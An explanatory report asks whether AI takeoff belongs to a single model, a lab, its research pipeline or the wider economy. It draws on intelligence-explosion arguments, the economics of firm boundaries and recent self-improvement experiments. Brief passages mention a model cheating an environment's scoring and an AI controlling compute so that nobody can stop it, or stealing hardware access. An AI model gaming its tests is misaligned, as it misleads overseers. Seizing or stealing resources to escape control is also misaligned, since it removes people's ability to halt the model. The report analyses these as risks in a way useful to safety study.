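# Whether AI takeoff belongs to a model, a lab or a wider sociotechnical system

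## What is takeoff, and what might it be a property of?

AI takeoff is a period in which AI's capabilities grow far faster than before because AI contributes to its own improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s but remained speculative until the mid-2020s, when the companies that build the most capable AI began giving it a large share of their own programming and research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that by May of that year Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits in early 2025.

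Disputes about AI takeoff are usually about whether it will happen and how fast. They also depend on assumptions, often unstated, about what is growing. It could be one trained model, the company that builds it, the partly automated research process inside that company, or the wider economy that supplies chips, data, money and ideas. The answer affects which dangers to expect and what regulators should watch.

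### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good published the original argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Yudkowsky (2013) quotes its central paragraph in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

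His paragraph describes a single step, from one machine to a better one. The philosopher Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an explosion requires this step to repeat, so that a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than the last.

Many later writers have doubted Good's word "unquestionably". Even if a machine can design a better machine, each improvement may be smaller than the last or take longer. Yudkowsky, who defends the possibility of an explosion, treats it as an open quantitative question whether gains in intelligence, reinvested, would keep producing large enough further gains. He calls the case in which they would not an "intelligence fizzle". The economists and AI researchers Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to Good directly in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.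 They argue that even if AI could do all of AI research, an explosion need not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short, and they use growth equations to distinguish the cases in which it would follow from those in which it would not.

Good also left out everything around the machine, which raises the question of what takes off. Designing a machine is intellectual work, but building and running one takes factories, electricity and somebody to pay for them.

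### The loop

Current versions of the argument start from ordinary AI research and do not need a single ultraintelligent machine. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, describes a two-part mechanism. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again. For example, an AI might write and test the code for a new training method, the method might yield a more capable or cheaper AI, and the company would put that AI to work on the next method. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time".

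Feedback circuits differ greatly in speed. A software advance can feed back into research almost at once, because a company can use an improved AI in its own work, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. For this reason, Chan and colleagues focus on a software intelligence explosion, which is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with computing hardware and human researchers held fixed.

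Loops of this kind are old. Engineers, for example, design better computer chips with tools that run on earlier chips. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ in how much of the work of producing its next generation it could take over. But a shortage of experiments, data, or people for the tasks that AI still does badly can slow research, and some steps, such as long training runs, take time.

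Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that they used "takeoff", "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism. Definitions of the same term also differ. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean capability going to infinity in finite time. For Chan and colleagues it means years of progress in months or less, which is a much weaker condition and the one most policy arguments use.

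The meaning of "takeoff" varies even more, and *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Barnett, 2020) compiles a taxonomy of its uses. In one entry, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures how long a system takes to go from roughly human level to an intellect far beyond that of humanity combined. He counts minutes to days as fast and decades or centuries as slow. In another, the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses world output, and calls takeoff slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A report from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

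These measures of speed track different things. Bostrom's tracks one system, Christiano's tracks the world economy, and the Open Philanthropy report's tracks AI as a technology, wherever it runs. Two people could therefore agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether takeoff had occurred.

### Four candidates

A model is a trained neural network, such as Claude Mythos Preview. It is identified by its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. A copy of the weights running in another data centre is still the same model, but changing the weights produces a different one.

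People usually use a model as part of an AI system, which is one or more models together with the tools, instructions and computing power they run with. Claude Code, for example, is a system in which a Claude model can edit files and execute programs. A system can improve while its model stays the same. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that the weights of today's models are frozen after training, and that developers then improve performance further with longer reasoning, document retrieval and access to tools.

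The second candidate is the lab, which is a company that develops frontier models, viewed as an organisation with staff, computing power, secrets and the right to decide what to do with them. In their interviews, Field and colleagues limited the term to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

The research pipeline is the chain of steps, increasingly done by AI, that turns ideas, code and experiments into a lab's next model. In one part of Anthropic's pipeline, Claude writes a change to the company's code, an automated Claude reviewer searches the change for bugs and security flaws, and human reviewers, who have become a bottleneck, try to keep up. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI was finishing 1% of the company's research and development work by itself in March 2026, with people supervising only at a high level, and 26% by August. A pipeline is narrower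 than a lab, which also has lawyers, customers and shareholders, but it could extend beyond the lab if some of its steps took place at other companies.

The wider system consists of the suppliers, rival labs, investors, users and governments on which a lab's progress depends. It also includes chip factories and electricity grids, and Anthropic concedes that these, rather than the model, could be the binding constraint on progress. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) predict that the next explosion will be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with humans, and think the picture of a single mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They rely largely on historical examples: language, writing and bureaucracy each made groups more intelligent without improving individual brains. These examples are a good reason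 to take the wider system seriously as a candidate, but they are weaker evidence about the speed of any particular loop, since an automated research process inside one company could still advance faster than the society around it.

The boundaries between the candidates can blur. Yudkowsky writes of smarter-than-human "agencies" to include well-coordinated groups, and Genewein and colleagues imagine fully automated corporations that act as agents in their own right. In such a company, the lab and the AI system would be nearly the same thing. Barnett's post credits the engineer Eric Drexler with the idea that self-improvement is a continuum, from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving only itself with hardly any outside help.

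### One advance, described four ways

When Anthropic published its account, Fortune (2026) wrote that the technology "may soon be capable of improving itself without meaningful human involvement". We can infer less from the word "itself" than it seems. Genewein and colleagues say that the "self" in self-improvement is purely structural, meaning that the process feeds back into itself, and that it implies nothing about what sort of self is involved.

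Suppose that an AI agent at a lab finds a change to the training code that lets the next model reach the same standard with half the computing power. Anthropic tests a small version of this on every model it releases. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model, and Claude has to speed that code up as much as it can without causing it to fail any of the tests of its results. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so they are weak evidence of how much faster a real training run would go.

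On one account, takeoff is a property of the model. A neural network discovers a better way to train neural networks, and the lab can use the saving to train a more capable successor, which will discover more. The skill is in the weights, which improve from one generation to the next. But the network that made the discovery has not changed, so the improvement is in the series of models rather than in any one of them. Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, to cover both this and an AI that edits its own files.

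A manager at the lab would instead say that the company has become better at making models. Its staff picked training cost as a problem worth solving, gave the agent the computing power to work on it, checked the answer, and decided to put the saving into a bigger training run instead of serving more customers. They also kept the method secret. On this account, a rival with a copy of the same weights but few chips would have gained much less.

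When training takes less compute, so do the pipeline's experiments. The lab can then test each new proposal sooner, which shortens the generation time. No particular model or manager matters much here, since the lab could replace either and the pipeline would keep running.

Viewed across the whole industry, the event looks almost routine. The agent's idea combined techniques that other researchers had published, it ran on a supplier's chips, and investors and customers paid for the work. Within months, rivals found the same technique. Genewein and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about threefold a year over the long run, mostly through many small changes, so the computing power needed for a given performance falls by two-thirds annually. At that rate, it halves in under eight months. A halving would be a sign of takeoff only if halvings began to arrive much faster than that.

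All four descriptions can be true at once. They differ over what the advance depended on, and so over what someone would have to change to speed it up or stop it.

### Three tests

To choose between the candidates takes some criterion. The three tests below are this report's own device and not a standard from the literature.

1. Where does the loop close? Find the smallest boundary whose outputs return as its main inputs.
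2. Who decides how the inputs are used?
3. Whose growth rate rises relative to everything outside?

The loop test builds on Cunningham and colleagues' definition of a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. The boundary has to be the smallest one because any loop that closes inside a lab also closes inside the world economy, which contains the lab. The test is limited to main inputs because some inputs cross any real boundary. The answer can depend on which input counts as the main one. If it is research labour, a pipeline that immediately uses new models to develop their successors comes close to closing the loop. If it is chips, or the money to buy them, the boundary has to be wider. Cunningham and colleagues also model an economic loop, in which better AI raises output and output pays for more computing power. They note that "output" can stand for one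 AI company's revenue or a country's whole GDP, so the same diagram can describe a loop around a lab or an economy.

A lab and its AI systems can each make some of the decisions in AI research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, although the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment, so the lab kept control over the purpose of the work while an AI system took over the day-to-day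 use of inputs.

Whether something has taken off depends on what it is compared with. Suppose five equal labs each double their models' capability every year, and then all five move to a tenfold increase every year. The AI industry has taken off relative to the rest of the economy, but no lab has taken off relative to the others. If only one lab makes the jump, its models are five times as capable as its rivals' after one year. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson have long disagreed about which of these patterns to expect.

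The tests can give different results. For example, a lab's agents might do nearly all of its research on rented chips, while its executives decide each week how to divide those chips between research and customers, and its methods reach competitors within a month. If research labour is the main input, the pipeline contains the feedback loop. The lab's executives make the decisions, but the whole industry's growth rate pulls away from that of its surroundings. Saying that the lab is taking off would therefore misidentify what is growing, even though the lab is in charge.

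## How does economics explain where a firm ends?

A lab rents chips, buys data, hires researchers and sells access to its models, so the boundary between the lab and its surroundings is unclear. Economists have studied the same problem for companies in general since the 1930s. Their explanations depend on the cost of dealing with outsiders and on who has the right to decide what happens to an asset in situations the contract doesn't cover.

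### Why there are firms at all

Coase (1937) pointed out in *The Nature of the Firm* that a workman who moves between departments of a company does so because somebody orders him to. In the economics textbooks of the time, prices directed production, and inputs moved to wherever they earned more. That description fails inside a company. If prices can coordinate production, it is puzzling that anyone sets up an organisation to do it by command.

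Coase's explanation was that using prices costs something, because a buyer has to discover the relevant prices and then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. Economists now use the term transaction costs for the costs of finding a partner, agreeing on terms and enforcing them when something is bought instead of done in-house. An employment contract replaces a long series of such deals with one. The worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits, and the contract needs to state only those limits. This suits a buyer who cannot forecast what it will need, such as a lab that hires an engineer in January without knowing which bugs she will fix in June.

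Running an organisation is costly too, or one giant company would produce everything. As a company takes on more transactions, each additional one may cost more to manage, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. Coase concluded that a company tends to grow until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as leaving it to the market or to another company. New technology can move that point either way. The telephone made it cheaper to manage a distant branch and also cheaper to deal with a distant supplier, so its effect on the size of companies depended on which cost fell further. The same will be true of AI agents. Governments can also move the boundary. A tax on sales between companies, but not on transfers within them, gives companies a reason to produce more in-house.

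This theory is hard to test as it stands, because one can explain any arrangement afterwards by saying it must have been cheaper. To predict anything, it has to specify which transactions are expensive to leave to the market.

### Williamson's conditions

Oliver Williamson developed the best-known way of telling them apart in the 1970s and 1980s. He assumed that people have bounded rationality and that some are opportunistic. Bounded rationality means that people try to act sensibly but cannot foresee or work out everything, so any long contract has gaps. Opportunistic people will mislead their partners or exploit those gaps when they benefit from it. Neither problem would do much harm alone, because people with perfect foresight could write a contract with no gaps, and reliably honest people could agree to settle fairly whatever came up.

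How much trouble the two cause together depends on the transaction. The most important factor is asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one particular relationship. A standard delivery van has almost none, while a machine that stamps doors for a single model of car has a great deal. Uncertainty adds to the trouble because it leaves more gaps in the contract. Frequency matters because a company recovers the cost of setting up an internal department only if it uses the department repeatedly. Williamson therefore expected companies to buy standard goods on the market and to handle recurrent, uncertain and highly specific transactions internally.

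### Hold-up

Asset specificity matters because it changes the two sides' bargaining positions once one of them has invested. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, gave the example of a publisher that leases a printing press for $5,500 a day. The owner just breaks even, because the press costs $4,000 a day in capital and $1,500 to run. Once the press is in place, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and push the rate down to nearly $3,500, since the owner couldn't get more from anyone else. Klein, Crawford and Alchian call the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent.

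This is hold-up, which means using a partner's sunk, relationship-specific investment to force worse terms on them. It can happen even without an initial monopoly. A hundred press owners might compete for the original contract, but whoever wins it and installs the press then faces one publisher. The publisher is also exposed, because a newspaper that misses an edition loses a lot of money, so the press owner can allege a breakdown and ask for more.

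Hold-up causes waste because the parties anticipate it. They invest less in assets specific to the relationship, or they pay for standby equipment and large stocks that they would not otherwise need. If nobody anticipated it, hold-up would only move money from one party to the other.

Suppliers of training environments, which are simulated tasks in which an AI model practises and receives a score, can face this effect. Suppose a supplier can spend $12 million on an environment worth $18 million to one lab and $4 million to anyone else. Building it would create a net gain of $6 million. But once the supplier has spent the money, the two sides bargain over the $14 million difference between selling to the lab and selling elsewhere. If they split that evenly, the supplier receives the $4 million it could get elsewhere plus $7 million, or $11 million. It would lose $1 million, so it does not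 build the environment.

With an even split, the supplier receives half of what the environment is worth to the lab plus half of what it is worth elsewhere. The supplier would therefore build it if another customer were willing to pay more than 6, even if that customer never bought anything, because a better alternative for the supplier raises the price the lab has to pay.

A contract could also solve the problem. If the lab promised 15 in advance, each side would gain 3. But that works only if the contract can describe the environment well enough for a court to tell whether the supplier has delivered it. Much of an environment's value may depend on details that neither side can write down beforehand, such as whether a model will find a way to cheat the scoring. The lab could then complain about the quality and reopen the price. Paying unconditionally in advance would not help either, because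 the supplier would gain more by keeping the money and building nothing.

The prospect of future business also protects companies. Klein and colleagues describe a buyer or seller who earns a premium on each deal and would lose all future premiums by cheating once. This protection weakens as the one-time gain from cheating grows, and it can fail if both sides know which deal will be the last. Klein and colleagues therefore predicted that one owner is more likely to hold both assets when the appropriable quasi-rent is larger. Newspaper publishers, who need a press nearby every night, generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who can wait for a press anywhere in the country, generally did not. The researchers considered such cases suggestive and called for more systematic work.

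### What ownership changes

If the lab bought the supplier, it would spend 12, receive 18 and keep the gain of 6. It is less clear why the purchase would end the conflict, since the supplier's former owner would still work there and be as self-interested as before. In *An economist's perspective on the theory of the firm*, Oliver Hart argues that Williamson did not explain precisely how integration reduces opportunism, or what it costs.

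*The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986) explains a firm's boundary by who owns which assets. It defines a firm as the assets it owns, and ownership as residual control rights, which are the rights to decide how an asset is used when a contract doesn't specify. Suppose a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies of a book and then wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention. If the printer owns the press, the publisher has to pay for the printer's consent. If the publisher owns it, the publisher doesn't need that consent to use the press and so bargains from a stronger position.

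Buying an asset therefore shifts the stronger bargaining position, and with it the incentive to invest, from one party to the other, though both remain as selfish as before. In Grossman and Hart's model, two managers each make an investment that no contract can specify, and later bargain over how to use the assets. They always reach an efficient agreement and split the gains equally. But when deciding how much to invest, each manager gives half the weight to what the investment would return if the talks broke down, even though they never do. The manager who owns the assets would do better without a deal and so invests more, possibly too much, while the one who gave them up invests too little.

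In the example, suppose the supplier's founder can also hunt for loopholes in the environment's scoring. The effort costs her 2, nobody can prove whether she made it, and it raises the environment's value by 6 to the lab and to anyone else. If she owns the company, after this effort she could sell the environment elsewhere for 10, and the lab values it at 24. The lab pays 10 + 7 = 17, which exceeds her total costs of 14, so she builds the environment and hunts for loopholes. The two sides together gain 10. If the lab owns the company, it already controls the improved environment and has no reason to pay her for past effort, so she does not make the effort and the total gain is only 6.

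Independence is better in this case. But if her effort raised the value by less than 3, she would again build nothing as an independent supplier, and ownership by the lab would be better. The right owner therefore depends on whose investment matters more.

Grossman and Hart argue that a lab that buys the company cannot make a binding promise to leave the founder in charge and interfere only when that is useful. Residual rights are by definition the powers that nobody managed to list in advance, so no contract can list the occasions on which the owner will refrain from using them. If such promises could be made binding, the lab could have both advantages by buying the company, merging could never do harm, and there would be no limit to the size of firms.

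They compared their theory with the insurance industry, where either the agent or the insurer can own the list of clients. Agents who owned their lists generated about 65% of premiums in property and casualty insurance but only about 12% in life insurance. This fits the theory, since the agent's service helps persuade clients to renew car and house policies, whereas life insurance customers seldom switch. The economist Howard Marvel had earlier offered another explanation, attributing differences of this kind to whether the insurer or the agent did the advertising.

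### People as well as machines

A lab's most valuable investments may be in the skills of its staff, and nobody can own those. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) extended the theory to employees by defining ownership solely as the right to exclude others from an asset. An owner who can shut a worker out of the machine she needs has indirect control over her, because she will learn the skills that strengthen her bargaining position with that owner. A customer of the firm has less power because it can stop dealing with the whole firm but cannot dismiss one employee and keep the rest.

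Hart and Moore use the example of a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240 to one tycoon and nothing to anyone else, and he can cook it only on the yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to share the 240 with both the skipper and the tycoon. His third would be only 80, so he does not learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper can be replaced, so the chef shares the 240 only with the tycoon. His half is 120, so he does learn it. More generally, the model implies that assets that are useless apart, like a railway track and its rolling stock, should have the same owner. It also implies that if an asset yields nothing without a particular person, that person should own it, even if they invest nothing.

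The gains from buying a firm are limited when the firm's value is in its people. Grossman and Hart mention a law firm with one lawyer and one client. If the client bought the firm, it might be no better able than before to get a special service from the lawyer.

### Why ideas are hard to sell

Research also produces knowledge, which is hard to sell even when the buyer and seller are honest. A buyer cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he "has in effect acquired it without cost" (Arrow 1962, *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*). Suppose that a researcher offers a lab a method for cheaper training. The lab will not pay much for an undisclosed method, but if she explains it, the lab can use it without paying. The lab might offer the average value of such methods in the past, but that is too little for an exceptional one.

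Patents and other property rights only partly solve the problem. Arrow noted that using information productively reveals at least part of it, that employees take it with them when they change firms, and that the boundary between one idea and a similar one is hard to define in law. When other organisations use knowledge without paying in full the organisation that produced it, economists call this a spillover.

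Arrow argued that markets probably pay for too little invention. His argument also bears on the boundaries of firms, though he was not trying to explain them. Someone who cannot safely sell an idea has reason to keep it secret and use it themselves, which favours doing research in the organisation that will apply the results. He also saw a drawback in this, since the inventor may be worse than others at exploiting the idea. And because people take their ideas with them when they leave, a company that owns its laboratories can still lose what it learned there.

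### The dispute over Fisher Body

For decades the standard historical example of hold-up was the relationship between General Motors (GM) and Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. In the account by Klein and colleagues, cars were changing from open, largely wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required specialised stamping machines. In 1919 GM agreed to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher under a ten-year contract. This protected Fisher's investment but left GM open to overcharging, so the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%. Demand then rose sharply. GM came to think the price was too high, and Fisher, on this account, refused to put its plants next to GM's assembly lines. GM found this intolerable and completed a merger with Fisher in 1926.

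Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, wrote that he had always considered this work an extension of Coase's. Coase (2000), in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors*, rejected the Fisher Body story as factually incorrect. He argued that Fisher's plants were not far from GM's, that it was implausible that the Fisher brothers would have chosen inefficient methods, and that GM bought only the 40% of the shares it did not already own. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, also stressed that GM had held 60% since 1919, and found that the companies trusted each other before the merger. Klein and colleagues had mentioned the 60% stake in a footnote, where they argued that the brothers kept complete control. The stake therefore weakens their account less than the location of the plants does.

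In *Asset specificity and holdups*, Klein (2009) later conceded that all the new Fisher plants of 1922–24 stood beside GM's. He maintained that there had still been a hold-up, because Fisher could threaten in negotiations not to build there without ever carrying out the threat. This is possible, but it makes the claim harder to check, since a successful threat would leave no badly located plant as evidence.

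Other historians of the case explain the merger differently. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, argues that GM first invested to gain access to the Fisher brothers' special skills and later bought the rest largely because it feared that they would leave. After the merger, GM owned every Fisher factory, but the brothers could still leave. *The holdup game* (2020) reports that in 1934, eight years later, William du Pont described a threat by the brothers to quit GM together as "almost a hold up".

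Coase also had a broader objection to the asset-specificity argument. He had thought of it in 1932, while visiting American factories, but dropped it after businessmen told him that contracts could deal with the risk. For example, a customer could buy the special equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. His favourite counterexample was A. O. Smith, a Milwaukee company that made car frames with machinery largely specific to its main customer, GM. The two companies stayed separate and worked together harmoniously for decades.

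Losing the Fisher Body example does not refute the logic of hold-up, but the A. O. Smith case shows that a merger cannot be inferred from specific assets alone. The customer-owned equipment is less of a problem for Grossman and Hart. Under their definition, a customer that owns the tools in its supplier's factory has already integrated to that extent, so the boundary between two firms can fall inside a single building.

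### Ownership and growth

The theory predicts that a lab will tend to own assets that are specific to its work, hard to describe in a contract and useless without each other. It will tend to buy standard inputs that many suppliers offer, and specialised inputs when an independent supplier's initiative matters more than the lab's control. It is more likely to use its research ideas than to sell them. Reputation, a second customer or a well-designed contract can reverse the prediction in a particular case.

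This largely answers the second of the three tests, who decides how the inputs are used. They are used as the contract specifies where it covers the matter, and otherwise as the owner decides. It helps much less with the feedback loop, because a loop can cross the boundaries of firms. If a lab buys a better training environment every week from an independent supplier, uses it to train a better model and sells the supplier access to that model, the improvement feeds back just as it would inside one company.

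The theory does not explain the speed of growth. In Grossman and Hart's model, people invest in the first period, then bargain and produce in the second. Better ownership can raise the amount they invest, but the model does not make this year's output an input to next year's research. It therefore cannot show whether each round of improvement will be larger or smaller than the last, even for a lab that owns all the assets it should under the theory.

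## Can a model take off by itself?

The theory of the firm leaves out how one round of improvement contributes to the next, which is the subject of Yudkowsky's essay on the intelligence explosion. He asks how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. Farming, science and computers greatly increased what humans could do, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to run on more hardware and improve its own algorithms, so Yudkowsky expects its growth to be much steeper than that of human societies.

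The outcome depends on the size of the return from reinvestment. In his pessimistic case, *w* units of work bring a gain of only log *w*. A thousand units then bring 6.908, and adding that gain to the next round's effort raises the return only to 6.915, so growth stops almost at once. In a middle case, which he loosely attributes to Hanson, each round of reinvestment returns slightly more than was put in. No single AI then contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, and the speedup happens across the world economy.

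To describe explosive growth, Yudkowsky borrows a number from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. The first nuclear pile, in Chicago in 1942, reached a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because some neutrons came late, from decaying fission products. Counting only the neutrons released immediately, *k* was 0.9946. If those alone had reached 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the pile only as an analogy for AI. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories could have a *k* above 1 and still grow slowly. An explosion requires high returns from changes the AI can make immediately, such as rewriting its software, or buying or stealing access to more hardware.

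Yudkowsky usually describes a single AI taking off, mainly because he expects these returns to be large. But large returns mean that a single AI takes off only under three further assumptions. First, the AI has to do most of the work of improving itself, or it is a product that people are improving quickly. Second, it has to control the inputs, above all computing power, or whoever controls them can stop it. Third, the result has to be the same AI, or the gains will belong to a series of AIs.

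### The crossover

According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point after which a system improves mainly through its own actions rather than other people's work on it. In his model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the effort going into improving the system) divided by recalcitrance (how hard the system is to improve). Programmers supply most of the optimisation power before the crossover. Once the system supplies most of it, each gain increases the effort behind the next one, and growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as quickly.

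In the reading guide's rephrasing, the crossover is the point where a project's inputs are mostly its own outputs. For example, if Google made its search engine 10% faster, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time, which is feedback but far too little to notice. Google would reach the crossover only if its products helped with nearly everything its employees do.

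Bostrom defined the crossover for a system, but the guide's example applies it to a project and then to a company with employees. This change is hard to avoid once someone lists the inputs, because a search engine supplies so few of them itself. A model that writes research code supplies many more, and AI's share of the work is rising quickly, according to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues. The crossover could be close if labour is the main input, but if chips, data and money count too, the lab and its suppliers still provide most of what goes into the next model.

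Yudkowsky thinks skill at designing AI would be enough for an AI's efforts to improve itself to matter, so Good asked for too much by requiring a machine that outdoes people at everything. As a lower limit, he suggests mice, which would hardly do better than chance at modifying mice. His upper limit is a fast AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann, with many copies working in parallel. If that could not build something better than itself, neither could humans. In recent experiments, current models have made helpful changes to themselves, which puts them well above the mouse.

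### Rewriting the scaffold

*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* criticizes the use of "self-improving" as "magic words" that explain everything. The term covers at least three different activities. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, which is the software around the model, including its prompts, memory, tools and control logic. An AI or its developers can change the weights of an existing model. Or an AI can help build a new model.

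*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known scaffold experiment. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the researchers used tests instead. They began with a simple coding agent that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its weights frozen, with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, their program picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent studied its own test records, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then tried to fix real software bugs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and it joined the archive if it could still edit code.

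The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. Its improvements were ordinary engineering, such as viewing a file by line numbers instead of all at once, or attempting a task several times and choosing the best result. The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent did all the editing, and the gains tapered off quickly. Agents that had become better at coding were therefore also better at improving agents, which cognitive reinvestment requires. But people wrote the rules for choosing agents from the archive, and the agents could not change them. Zhang and colleagues also say the frozen model limits what their system can achieve.

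A more recent experiment shows where such gains can level off. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, had an agent write seven separate modifications of its own code in each generation and then combine the parts that fitted together. The agent got no test scores to guide it, only automatic checks that the program still worked. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average score on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the run they analysed in detail, the agent solved 36 of the 60 tasks at the start, 49 after its first successful update and 52 after ten generations.

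The run that began with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, and a scaffold that people had already refined showed a different pattern. Its score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after the first successful update, 80.0% after the third and 83.3% after the sixth, so most of the gain came after the first update. Neither run provides much evidence about a final limit. A test score cannot exceed 100%, and the remaining tasks tend to be the hardest, so scores would flatten somewhat even if the agent kept improving at a steady rate.

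There is also a theoretical argument for a limit, which Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) set out in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*. If a frozen model starts at a quality of 0.6 and could never exceed 0.9, whatever scaffold it built for itself, its future gains can total no more than 0.3, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. The arithmetic is sound, but they acknowledge that the ceiling is an assumption. They propose adding capabilities one at a time to test whether a richer scaffold extends what a fixed model can do, but they have not run that experiment. Ord reaches a similar conclusion less formally. He expects that an agent redesigning its own scaffold would make some gains very quickly and then run out, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

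### Changing the weights

If frozen weights limit a model, the obvious remedy is to let it change them. Researchers have recently let models edit their own weights directly, without the usual training procedure. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that diagnosed its own failures, changed the weights responsible within one conversation, and then did better on 490 problems it had not seen. However, each session started from the original weights, so edits did not carry over from one session to the next.

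In *Self-WSP* (2026), a model edited its own weights over several rounds, and the edits accumulated. An outer program kept the version that did best on a set of validation problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model's score rose from 28.7% to 62.2% after eight rounds. Most of that gain came early, with one particular edit to a single layer of the network. Other runs gained little after the fourth round, and the best of those fell from 53.3% to 51.6%. On MATH500, a harder set, three models that had already been through four rounds continued to the twelfth. One model's score rose three points, one ended where it had started, and one fell from 28.4% to 23.4%.

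The most important result for takeoff is that the models got better at mathematics but not at editing neural networks, which is a different skill. A model can therefore keep changing itself and get better at its job without its next improvement becoming any easier. The agents in the *Darwin Gödel Machine* had an advantage here, because the tests measured coding, the same skill they used to improve themselves.

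Ordinary training on a model's own output can even make it worse. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which each generation of two small models trained on text written by the previous generation. By the fifth generation, the two models' perplexity on real text, a measure of how badly they predict it, was 2.13 and 1.46 times that of equivalent models trained only on real data. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a technical overview, gives several reasons why such loops degrade. The generated data lose variety, new training can overwrite weights that held earlier knowledge, and a model's assessments of its own work are biased.

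Labs can avoid much of this by checking the output first. Chan and colleagues note that in mathematics and coding, models already generate their own attempts and learn from whether those attempts succeed. They also suggest that repeatedly improving one model this way could partly replace long training runs. But the model then depends on something outside its weights, such as a test that the code must pass. In AI research, the check is often an experiment that requires chips to run.

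### What the weights leave open

Weights alone do not determine how capable an AI is. Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the scaffold that their agents had developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same weights, the newer model solved 19.0% of the tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one. OpenAI's o3-mini also improved, from 23.0% to 33.0%. An improvement that also works with another company's model belongs to the AI system rather than to the model that found it, and the lab can move it to whichever model it likes.

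How much work a model does also depends on how many copies run and for how long. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, if running costs are like today's, a single frontier company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. One model could then do vastly more work this year than last without any change to its weights. But this growth requires the chips, and whoever has them could get it from any equally good model.

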